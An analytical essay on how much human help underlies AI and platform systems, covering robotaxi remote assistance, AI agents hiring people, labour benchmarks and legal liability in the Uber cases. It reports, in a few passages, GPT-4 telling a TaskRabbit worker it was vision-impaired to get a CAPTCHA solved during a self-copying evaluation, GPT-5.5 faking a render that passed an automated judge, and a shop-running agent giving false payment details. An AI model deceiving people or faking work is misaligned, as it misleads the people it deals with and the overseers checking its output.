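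It is less clear how much of the work people do in Amazon's checkout-free shops. The Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to identify what shoppers take, and charges them after they leave. In April 2024, The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, against an internal target of 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India did this work. Amazon called the report inaccurate. It said the staff mostly labelled video to improve the system, and checked only a small minority of shopping visits, when the software wasn't sure what someone had taken.

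The two sides may be counting different work. Suppose people review 700 of every 1,000 visits, 650 to train the software and 50 to decide what the customer owes. The intervention rate is 70 per cent if every review counts, but 5 per cent if only the billing decisions do. Removing the reviewers would immediately affect at most those 50 bills, but the software might get worse over the following months as shops changed their products and nobody labelled new video. Neither account is easy to check, because the figure of 700 came from an insider and Amazon hasn't published the relevant records.

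Driverless taxis rely on remote assistance, in which a person in an office responds to a query from the car or suggests a route. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, had to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and that many requests took seconds or resolved themselves before anyone looked.

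A car can ask for help every 4 miles and still get help only 3 per cent of the time. At an average of 10 miles an hour, it asks every 24 minutes, and each session lasts about 43 seconds. The same help can sound like constant supervision when reported as about one intervention per four-mile trip, or negligible when reported as a share of driving time. Neither figure measures how many trips would have failed without the help.

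Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most 2.3 per cent of the fleet can be getting help at once. The share of cars on the road getting help could be higher, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Waymo says that its assistants advise the car and don't drive it. The staffing figure can rule out a hidden driver for every car, but it doesn't show how often the cars request help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's cars an autonomy score of 4 instead of 5, partly because the cars may request help in unusual situations.

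A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave some evidence of what is lost when too few people are available to help. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but that a surge of requests caused delays. Some cars blocked junctions while they waited. With 70 assistants, a fleet of 3,000 can cope if 2 per cent of the cars (60) need help at once, but if 10 per cent (300) do, 230 have to wait.

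## Judging what the system can do

Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but during the San Francisco power cut some of them had to wait for an assistant. The cars crossed less reliably without enough assistants available. Most claims about what a platform or an AI agent can do similarly leave out the help it needs to do it reliably.

Whether a system counts as an agent affects what we mean when we say it can do something. We usually mean that an agent would succeed if it tried, and trying includes looking for another way when the first one fails. For software that only applies a rule, the claim covers little beyond the conditions that engineers have tested.

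### What people can do together

The logician Marc Pauly defined collective ability precisely in his coalition logic of 2002. He writes [*C*]*φ* to say that the group *C* can bring about the result *φ*. The formula is true if the members have a joint strategy, a plan with a part for each of them, that produces *φ* whatever those outside the group do. On a board of three that decides by majority, any two directors can pass a motion however the third votes, but no director can pass it alone.

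In this logic, the abilities of separate groups combine. If, whatever happens, a kitchen can have a meal ready by seven and a courier can be at its door by seven, the two together can bring about both. The group doesn't have to be an agent, and its members don't even have to know they form a group. The drivers in a traffic jam can clear it, in Pauly's sense, if some way of driving would get them all moving, even though none of them is organising the others.

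A joint strategy can exist without anyone being able to use it. Imagine two people in separate rooms, each with a red door and a blue door, who win a prize if they walk through doors of the same colour. Two joint strategies guarantee this, both choosing red or both choosing blue, so the pair can win. But each person knows only that a winning strategy exists, not which one the other is following. If each chooses by tossing a coin, they match only half the time.

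If the first person can send the second one message, "I'm taking red", and the second acts on it, they always win. If the message gets through with probability *m*, and they otherwise choose at random, they win with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, which is 95 per cent when *m* is 0.9. The message matters more in a larger group, because *n* people choosing at random between two doors all match with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 512 for ten people.

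A dispatch platform supplies messages of this kind. The drivers and passengers in a city could always have paired themselves up efficiently, so in coalition logic the platform adds nothing to what they can do together, but they succeed far more often with it. The platform can't bring about a single trip without them, because every driver might refuse.

Random choice is also too low a standard for judging how much the platform contributes. People who often face the two doors would soon settle on always taking red, and cities had taxi ranks and telephone dispatchers before they had apps. The right comparison is with the best arrangement people would use without the platform.

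### A form for capability claims

A complete claim about what a system can do specifies the system's boundary, the outside help it gets, the money and time it uses, who chose its goal, and how often it succeeds. The table applies these criteria to two common claims.

| | "The platform can drive you home" | "The AI agent can deliver a parcel" |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Firm, software and drivers | Model and tools |
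| Outside help | Little, beyond roads and maps | A courier carries the parcel; the user supplies money and accounts |
| Cost | The fare and the wait for a car | The courier's fee and the hours until she is free |
| Who chose the goal | The passenger | The user, or the software if it decided that something had to be sent |
| Reliability | Share of requests that end at the passenger's door | Share of errands that end with the parcel in the right hands |

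The first claim is true only if the drivers count as part of the system. Without them, the firm and its software can only try to arrange the drive, and they would fail if the drivers went on strike.

Reliability depends on what one counts as an attempt. A ride-hailing platform might receive 1,000 requests, find drivers for 900 and complete 890 trips. It completes 98.9 per cent of the trips that drivers accept but only 89 per cent of those that passengers request. Passengers need the second figure because it includes the requests that no driver accepted.

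For the parcel, a complete claim might be "when a user asks, this software can get a parcel across town eight times out of ten, given a courier's help, $25 and three hours". This is much more useful than "the AI agent can deliver a parcel" because each part of it can turn out to be wrong. The software's own reports are a poor source for the success rate because they may include deliveries that never happened.

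Anyone who claims that a system can do something also has to state who chose the goal, because software that reliably sends every parcel it is told to send may still fail to detect an order that has gone unsent for a week.

### Whether hiring a person transfers her abilities

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) writes that an AI agent that hires people "gains all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to". It can have them drive cars and move objects, and it can use their senses, for example by asking a courier whether some food smells bad before she delivers it. Krook concludes that fairly simple AI agents are already capable of physical crimes, because the people they hire may not know what they are taking part in.

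Software can now cause physical events without having a body, and anyone assessing its risks should take that into account. But a householder who hires a plumber gains only a way of getting her pipes mended, not the ability to mend them herself. She still needs a plumber who is willing, arrives in time, charges a price she can pay, understands the problem and does the work properly. The same conditions apply to software that hires people.

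People may not respond to the offer. Of the 779 RentAHuman tasks that YeckehZaare studied, 404 showed at least one application, so almost half showed none. Some listings were new and posters had cancelled many others, so this figure doesn't measure how often people refuse. But an agent can't assume it will find a worker just because hundreds of thousands of people have profiles.

Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) gives an idea of how quickly, cheaply and well software could get work done by hiring freelancers. Toloka, a company that sells a service combining AI and human experts, posted 94 office tasks on the freelance marketplace Upwork, such as collecting business contacts or writing a market report. For each task, it took the cheapest acceptable bid, usually from someone with a job success rate above 80 per cent. The median price was $50. Half the freelancers took more than 4.6 hours to start,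 and the median time from posting to result was 35 hours. Evaluators who didn't know where the results came from rated 53.2 per cent of them good and 21.3 per cent bad.

Instructions are another source of failure. Krook reproduces a RentAHuman listing that asked someone to be at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi for a man called David. The listing is clearer than most requests, but it doesn't say how long to wait if David is late. A sensible worker will use her own judgement and wait a few minutes or send a message, and the person or program that wrote the listing may never learn that she had to.

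The agent also has to find out whether the work is any good. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, shows how hard this is. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that the test's developers built to open each piece of work in the relevant programs and decide whether a client would accept it. They tuned the judge on the work of older models. It then accepted 17.9 per cent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. So even if the judge accepted everything that the human evaluators did, about two-thirds of what it accepted was not good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that the model was misshapen. The judge was assessing other AI systems'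 work, so its error rate for people's work may differ, but a complicated file is just as hard to open and inspect when a person made it.

A poster who can't inspect the work can ask the worker for more proof, which shifts the burden of verification to the worker. YeckehZaare found that 30.9 per cent of the tasks asked for proof of identity, 26.6 per cent for a video, and 19.4 per cent for work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how much a listing demands, 56.2 per cent scored 4 or 5. The study measured advertised demands and didn't observe whether workers met them, refused or got paid. It also didn't separate proof from the task itself, and a request to post from one's own account, for example, may be the whole job.

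That last possibility affects Krook's argument too, because only 48.5 per cent of the tasks involved acting in the physical world. In nearly a quarter, the worker had to use or verify an outside account. So posters often want a person's verified identity or account in good standing rather than their physical presence. Of the 72 tasks that carried an agent or bot label, 75 per cent involved physical action. But those tasks were posted under few displayed names, and 30 of them were research fieldwork, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

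Failures accumulate over a plan with several errands, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a suitable person accepts an errand in time with probability 0.9, understands it with probability 0.9, does it properly with probability 0.95, and supplies proof of completion that the software reads correctly with probability 0.9. The errand succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.69, so a plan that needs five such errands works about 16 per cent of the time. Repeating each failed errand once raises this to about 61 per cent, provided the software detects every failure.

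Krook could reply that a criminal needs to succeed only occasionally, and that an agent can make many attempts at once. This is a fair point about risk, since a 16 per cent chance of success would be too low for a delivery business but high enough to concern the police. It doesn't justify the word "all", though, because the agent still lacks whatever people won't do for it, can't do in time or can't prove they have done.

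### A hired worker in 2023 and AI-run shops

In the best-known early case of software hiring a person, the software needed a lot of help. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether an early version could gather resources and copy itself. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

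The team had no tool that let GPT-4 use web pages, so a researcher operated the browser, carrying out the model's commands and describing the pages to it. The model wrote the deceptive message, but it could not have placed the order by itself. In the same tests, it was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help. Engineers have since built the tools it lacked, so the episode is now mainly of historical interest. People still cite it as if the model had hired someone unaided.

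Running a shop tests a system over a longer period. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in realistic jobs, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist. At one point it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which a language model can't do. The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

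The shop failed because the model set prices badly and was too easily persuaded. Hiring more people to stock shelves would not have fixed this, since the human staff already carried out the model's requests. Krook's argument concerns physical abilities, which were easy to hire in this trial.

The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025. Newer models ran it with better records of stock and customers, and branches opened in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributed some of the improvement to procedures that people had imposed, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The model remained unreliable as an employer. When someone reported thefts, it offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In the same month, Wall Street Journal journalists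 persuaded a similar agent to give away the contents of their newsroom's vending machine, and the agent ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has since replaced the models involved. The trials are still useful because they separated the decisions, which the software made, from the physical work, which people did throughout. No one can make that separation for an AI-run business that publishes only its profits.

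### Results with and without human help

The most demanding test of AI agents working alone is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on Upwork. The projects include an animated advertisement and a set of floor plans. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Trained evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

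When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. In the latest results on its public leaderboard, less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passes 38, or 15.8 per cent. With so few projects, chance could shift a score by a few percentage points, but it could not account for an increase this large.

Part of the increase comes from a better set-up. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. For the newest ones, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes are legitimate because an agent's harness is part of the system under test, but they mean that the increase doesn't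 measure improvement in the models alone.

AI agents' success rate on the index didn't fall as the time a professional had needed went up, so the index can't be summarised as a length of task they can handle. The agents finished some long jobs, such as digital art or coding, in minutes, but couldn't do some quick ones, such as transcribing music. A reliability figure from the index therefore applies to the whole mixture of projects and is a poor guide to any particular kind.

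"Unaided" also needs qualifying, because before the agent starts, somebody has worked out what the client wants, written a sufficient brief and gathered the files. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved physical labour or talking to the client, the parts of a job where an AI agent would be most likely to need people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, therefore warn that even high scores on such tests wouldn't imply that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

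Fable 5 is the newest model on the leaderboard, but stronger ones have come out since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Measuring what human help adds requires testing the same software with and without it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *UpBench*, using 322 jobs from Upwork, their employer. They chose simple jobs with a fixed price and clear requirements. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and a job counted as complete only if the result met every criterion marked critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer explained which criteria it had missed and why, and the agent tried again.

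| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The help made a clear difference, but about four in five of the jobs that got it still failed. The figures in the middle column are slightly lower than one round could achieve, because some failed jobs never got a second attempt. If Claude had retried all its failed jobs and passed 23.3 per cent of them, its total would have been about 54 per cent.

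It isn't certain that the feedback caused the improvement. As People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out, Yi and colleagues didn't let the agents retry the failed jobs without feedback. If Claude would have passed 10 per cent of them on a second attempt without it, the feedback accounts for 13 of the 23 percentage points. The agents were also basic, with no web access, and all three models are now old. Current models would presumably complete more of these jobs alone, leaving people less to add, or at least only the harder cases.

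Help is worth having only if the job is valuable enough. Yi and colleagues express this with a break-even value. If help raises the success rate from *s*₁ to *s*₂ and the cost from *c*₁ to *c*₂, it pays when a successful result is worth more than

(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/(*s*₂ − *s*₁).

Help raised Claude's success rate by 0.115. If a freelancer charges $10 for a round of feedback, a successful result has to be worth more than 10/0.115, or about $87, for the feedback to be worth buying. At $20 a round, it has to be worth more than about $174. This calculation assumes that a failure is worth nothing but does no harm. If a bad result does damage, as a wrong tax return would, help is worth buying even for less valuable results.

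Combining people with software had a better result in Toloka's trial, the source of the figures on hiring freelancers. In Toloka's service, Tendem, an AI agent does most of the work, and human experts check the plan, correct drafts and take over when the agent gets stuck. On the 94 tasks, evaluators rated 74.5 per cent of Tendem's results good, against 53.2 per cent for the freelancers and 40.4 per cent for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product working alone. Tendem's median time was about 16 hours, less than half the freelancers' but far longer than ChatGPT Agent's six minutes. Its median price was $32, but a few difficult tasks needed a lot of expert time, which raised its average price to $69, above the freelancers' $48.

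These numbers don't isolate the effect of adding people. Toloka didn't run its own AI agent alone on the 94 tasks, so Tendem's 34-point lead over ChatGPT Agent could be partly due to different software. Its lead over the freelancers could be partly due to more skilled people, since Tendem's experts had passed entrance tests and the freelancers had submitted the lowest acceptable bids. Toloka also gave the freelancers no instructions about whether to use AI, so some of the "human only" work may have involved AI.

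| Results from | Interest in the outcome | Software alone | With human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit that warns of AI risks; its partner, Scale, sells services to AI companies | 15.8% (Fable 5) | Not tested |
| Yi and colleagues | Upwork sells freelancers' work, including work alongside AI | 39.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 51.2% |
| Toloka | Toloka sells the hybrid service that came first | 40.4% (ChatGPT Agent) | 74.5% (Tendem) |

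The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks and the standards for passing differ. Upwork and Toloka both found that AI needs people, and both profit if customers believe this. Their conclusion is plausible, but someone with no financial interest in the result needs to confirm the size of the benefit. An experiment could give a current AI agent the same jobs under three conditions: one attempt, a second attempt without help, and a second attempt after a person's advice.

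### Whether firms and markets are already superintelligent

With human help, firms achieve far more than any of these systems. Nobody could build an airliner alone, and a large company builds hundreds a year. Some people conclude that superintelligence, or intelligence far beyond the human level, is nothing new. In a 2017 talk, for example, the novelist Charles Stross described companies as old and very slow artificial intelligences. If that is right, we should be able to learn a good deal about superintelligent machines from our centuries of experience with companies.

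The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of collective superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms, across many very general fields, any cognitive system that exists today. Present-day firms can't meet this definition because they are among the systems that exist today. Bostrom sees them as lesser examples of the same thing, which could become a superintelligence if their members or their organisation improved enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also sets the standard above existing organisations, describing artificial superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. Neither definition explains what present-day firms lack.

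Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, accepts that a group can outdo any individual at many things, but argues that adding people does little to improve the quality of each piece of thinking. One of his examples is a 1999 chess match between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and more than 50,000 people. They discussed each position online, heard suggestions from four strong young players and voted on their moves. They played far better than almost any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky concludes that our experience with companies is a poor guide to a machine that thinks better than any person at every step.

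One match can't settle this, particularly as the crowd nearly matched its opponent and voting is a crude way to choose a move. But there are general reasons to expect the pattern. Suppose each person who tries a problem solves it with probability *p*, independently of the others, and anyone can recognise a correct answer. Then a group of *n* people solves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a group of 5,000 succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, although any one member would almost certainly fail. If the problem is beyond every member, *p* is zero and a group of any size fails. And if nobody can recognise the correct answer, someone may find it and the group may still vote for something else.

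People who divide up a job also have to talk to each other. Take a job of 100 hours that splits perfectly, in which every worker has to spend half an hour with each of the others. With *n* workers, each spends

100/*n* + 0.5(*n* − 1)

hours. One worker needs 100 hours, and 14 workers need about 13.6 hours each. Fifty need 26.5, because they spend most of that time in meetings. A firm can reduce the meetings by dividing people into teams, but then some information doesn't reach everyone who could use it.

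Some steps can't be divided. If the drive home takes half an hour, a platform with 10,000 drivers still needs half an hour to get a passenger there. A proof in which every line depends on the one before is similar, as is a design that one person has to understand as a whole to see that two parts conflict. Bostrom says that collective intelligence works best on problems that people can split into parts, solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants.

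Markets do this with even less central direction than firms. A market can supply a city with bread every morning, using information about wheat, wages and rents that no baker has. But this is collective ability in Pauly's sense, and prices serve the same role as the message in the two-door example. If the market isn't an agent, as the List and Pettit account implies, nobody can set it a new problem by asking. Someone has to offer to pay for a solution and wait to see whether anybody accepts.

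The claim that firms are superintelligent needs the same details as the claim about the parcel. With thousands of suppliers, several years and billions of dollars, a large aircraft maker can produce an airliner that no individual could. It can't produce an idea that is beyond everyone who works for it or sells to it. The firm is therefore superhuman in the amount and variety of work it can do, but roughly human in the difficulty of each step.

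Large groups of AI agents might not share all of these limits, and Genewein and colleagues list such groups as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Copies of one model can work at the same time, and handing over a complete record of what each has done is much easier for them than holding a meeting is for people, so communication would limit them less. Steps that must be done in order would still take as long as the fastest copy needs for each. Copies could also easily share a blind spot, in which case repeated attempts would fail for the same reason.

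## Deciding whose act it was and who is answerable

A passenger who is hurt during a ride booked through an app may have a claim against the driver, the company behind the app, or both. This depends largely on whether the company supplied the ride or only introduced her to a driver who did. Being answerable can mean owing money under a contract, having to pay for harm, being guilty of a crime or deserving moral blame, and different parties can be answerable in different senses.

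### Whether Uber supplied transport

In 2014, a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition, because neither Uber nor its non-professional drivers had the licences that local taxi rules required. The judge asked the EU's highest court whether Uber provided an electronic service, which EU law largely exempts from national licensing, or a transport service, which each country may regulate.

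In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber's service was transport. The court accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a separate service from driving the passenger. But it found that without the app, these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the rides. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver a share, and had some control over the cars and the drivers' conduct, including the power to exclude drivers. The court therefore concluded that connecting drivers with passengers was an integral part of a larger service that consisted mainly of transport.

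The Uber drivers' need for the app can't have been enough to decide the case, since they needed a phone network too. The same court decided a similar case the other way in 2020, when it treated Star Taxi App, in Romania, as an electronic service. That app passed requests to licensed taxi drivers who were already in business, and it neither set nor collected their fares. Both apps matched passengers with cars, so the different results came from Uber's influence over the drivers and their prices.

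### What the UK Supreme Court counted as control

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, who drove for Uber in London, claimed the minimum wage and paid leave. British law gives these rights to "workers", a category that includes employees and some self-employed people who work as part of someone else's business. Uber replied that its drivers contracted directly with passengers and that its London company was only the drivers' booking agent, in the legal sense of "agent".

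In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court found no factual basis for the claim that Uber London was the drivers' agent. Nobody becomes another person's legal agent merely by claiming to be. The principal has to confer the authority or lead a third party to believe that she has. The clause calling Uber London the drivers' agent was in Uber's terms for passengers, and there was no evidence that drivers had received those terms. The judges concluded that Uber London itself contracted with the passengers and needed drivers to carry out its obligations. Deliveroo's claim to act as a restaurant's agent is stronger, because restaurants agree to it in their own terms.

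The judges also declined to start from the written contract when deciding whether the drivers were workers. They looked instead at how tightly Uber controlled the service, and compared the service with a typical hotel-booking site. Minimum wage law protects people who have little say over their contracts. If the contract's wording settled the matter, the company that drafted it could decide whether the law applied to itself.

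| | Uber, as the court found it | Hotel-booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Uber sets the fare, and the driver may not charge more | The hotel sets the rate |
| Choice of supplier | The app offers the ride to the nearest driver | The customer compares hotels |
| Standard of service | Uber vets cars and recommends the route | The hotel decides what to offer |
| Ratings | Uber uses them to warn and remove drivers | The site publishes them to help customers choose |
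| Later contact | Uber prevents it | The site allows it |

Drivers could choose when and where to work, and could turn down rides. But Uber hid the destination until the passenger was in the car, and it warned drivers who accepted fewer than 80 per cent of requests. If they didn't improve, Uber logged them off for ten minutes when they declined three rides in a row. Uber called this a "penalty" in an internal document, and the judges compared it to docking pay. They concluded that drivers were free to stay at home, but were Uber's workers while they were logged in and willing to drive.

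Kocher (2021), in *Reshaping the legal categories of work*, describes how courts usually decide whether a worker is an employee. A court takes general criteria, such as subordination and integration into the business, looks for facts that indicate them, and weighs those facts together. No single fact is decisive, so changes to an app can alter the result. JURIST reports that France's top court departed from its earlier position in July 2025 after Uber adjusted its app, and that an Amsterdam appeals court ruled in January 2026 that similar drivers were not employees. Kocher adds that tests designed for direct orders tend to miss indirect control through ratings, and that crowd workers have hardly ever counted as employees.

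### Why control doesn't make the software an agent

Suppose Uber had used clerks with a rulebook instead of dispatch software. The clerks would offer each ride to the nearest driver, calculate the fare by a fixed formula and suspend any driver who refused three rides in a row. Both courts would probably have reached the same conclusions, because Uber would have had the same control over fares and drivers. Neither judgment addressed whether the software represented its surroundings or would adapt if its actions had different effects.

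An AI agent that plans a holiday, finds that a hotel is full and rearranges the trip is much more plausibly pursuing a goal than a fixed dispatch rule is. But that doesn't make its owner a supplier of hotel rooms, because the hotels still set the prices and provide the beds.

The judgments support saying that the firm acted, since Uber used software to set fares and remove drivers. That doesn't make its drivers members of the firm, since they have no part in forming its aims.

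Whether a company is "only an intermediary" can also depend on which law is at issue. In an earlier tax case about hotel bookings, British judges had started from the written contracts. The UK Supreme Court said this was right for value added tax, because tax law generally leaves businesses free to choose the form of their transactions. Two courts could therefore both be right if one treated a company as an intermediary for tax and the other treated it as an employer for the minimum wage.

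### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) puts similar reasoning into legislation. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), national law must presume that a person is employed when the facts indicate "direction and control", and the platform must then prove otherwise. Automated monitoring and automated decisions are among the facts that count, whatever the contract calls the relationship. For relationships that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

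That date was also the deadline for member states to pass the necessary laws. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, named the same three countries on the day before the deadline. About half of the other 24 were debating laws, but few seemed likely to finish in time. The two reports aren't independent, since Simet works for Human Rights Watch. The delay matters because workers generally can't use a directive against a private company until national law implements it.

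The directive gives workers the right to be informed about the automated systems that manage them, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. It also bans dismissal by algorithm, and only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Courts may have to settle whether this covers an automatic ten-minute log-off, which restricts an account only briefly.

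The ban will achieve little if people merely confirm what the software proposes. Someone who has to review 200 account closures in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, hardly enough to read a courier's explanation. The firm could then name a person as responsible for each decision, although the software would have determined nearly all of them.

### Who hires when software does the hiring

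In the Uber cases, the drivers or competitors could sue a company. When an AI agent posts an errand, the apparent employer isn't a legal person, so it can't owe the courier her fee. JURIST names the developer, the account's owner and the platform as possible parties to the contract. Another is the user who asked for the errand, who may not own the account. Each is plausible in different circumstances.

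| Possible party | When it is the likeliest |
|---|---|
| User | She asked for the delivery and is paying for it herself |
| Account holder | An employee sends the software on an errand using her firm's account |
| Developer | It sells errands as its own service and its software arranges them |
| Platform | It sets the price, selects the courier and controls the work |

Under the tests in the Uber judgments, a marketplace such as RentAHuman looks more like the hotel site than like Uber, because whoever posts the task sets the price and chooses the worker. But the site holds the money until the work is done, which makes it somewhat more like Uber. JURIST argues that an algorithm's very exact instructions strengthen a worker's claim to be an employee. That may be right for someone who takes such jobs every day, but the argument is weaker for a single errand, because the UK judges accepted that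 occasional work can indicate independence.

The posting can create a contract even though no person read it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, provides for contracts between a person and an "electronic agent" even if nobody reviewed what the program did. Despite the name, the Act treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay the customer about C$812.

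Responsibility is harder to assign when the software exceeds its instructions. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million from a $100,000 investment on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which platforms are acceptable, when the software should ask for consent, or whether it may hire anyone.

Suppose a user sets a limit of $25 for delivering a form, and the software promises a courier $250. If a human assistant had done this, the user might still owe the money. The assistant would have lacked actual authority to make the offer, but he would have had apparent authority if the user's own conduct had led the courier to believe he was authorized. Software can't be a legal agent under the *Restatement*, so a court would have to apply the rule by analogy or treat the offer as the user's own mistake. Either way, what the courier could see would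 matter. If the profile displayed the $25 limit, she could hardly have relied on an offer of $250.

### Delegation and workers who don't know the purpose

Under agency law, an agent who has permission may appoint a subagent, and must then answer to the principal for what the subagent does. If an estate agent sends a junior colleague who signs the wrong lease, the owner can complain to the estate agent. When the intermediary is software, nobody holds the estate agent's position, so the user has to deal with the person at the end of the chain or with a company that has agreed to take responsibility for the software.

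Most hired couriers aren't legal agents, because they carry things and don't make contracts in the user's name. They are usually independent contractors, and a customer doesn't normally have to pay for harm a contractor carelessly causes. If the courier knocks over a pedestrian, the pedestrian's claim is against the courier. The user might share the liability if she gave the software an impossible deadline, since that would be her own carelessness.

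In criminal law, what each person knew matters most. A hypothetical in JURIST describes a client who tells an AI agent to find out everything about someone's daily routine. The software assigns one worker to note when a person leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to record which car is parked at another address. Each errand looks harmless, and only the client and the software have all the results.

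If the client wants to stalk the person, the law handles the case fairly well. The innocent agent principle treats someone who gets an unknowing person to carry out a crime as having committed it himself. The workers lack a guilty mind, and the client is still liable if software gives the instructions. A worker who realizes what is going on and continues is no longer innocent, so Krook ties a worker's liability to her knowledge.

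The answer is much less clear if the client had a lawful purpose. Suppose a debt collector asks only for a debtor's current address, and the software organises the surveillance by itself. The workers knew too little to be guilty, the client didn't intend any surveillance, and the software can't be guilty in law. The client might be reckless if the software had done this before and he used it again without checking. If it was the first time, perhaps nobody is guilty of any offence.

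### Responsibility gaps

In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". As Krook summarises the argument, we normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control, so blaming the manufacturer seems unfair. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Krook adds the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that none of them is clearly to blame.

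The argument is stronger for blame than for compensation. A company may be unable to foresee a particular accident and still know roughly how many accidents to expect. If its software arranges 10,000 errands a year and one in 1,000 causes £500 of damage, the company should expect to pay £5,000 a year, or 50 pence per errand. It can add this to the price or buy insurance. Strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, can therefore compensate the person who suffers the damage even if nobody did anything blameworthy. The EU has moved some way in this direction. Its revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, but the injured person must still show that the product was defective.

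Krook wants to go further and make users and workers strictly liable for the commonly known risks of AI agents. This is reasonable for users, who choose to use the software and benefit from it, but harder to justify for workers. A courier who earned $20 for carrying a sealed box could be convicted of a crime she knew nothing about, even though she had less information than anyone else in the chain. Krook also proposes strict liability in cases of public harm for developers, who are better able to reduce the risk.

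### Whether software could be responsible itself

In 2021, List proposed another way to fill the gap. We already hold companies responsible, although they aren't human. If their capacities justify this, an AI system with the same capacities could be responsible too. List defends this conclusion tentatively. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if they were built to function as moral agents, or if some person or firm had taken on the liability.

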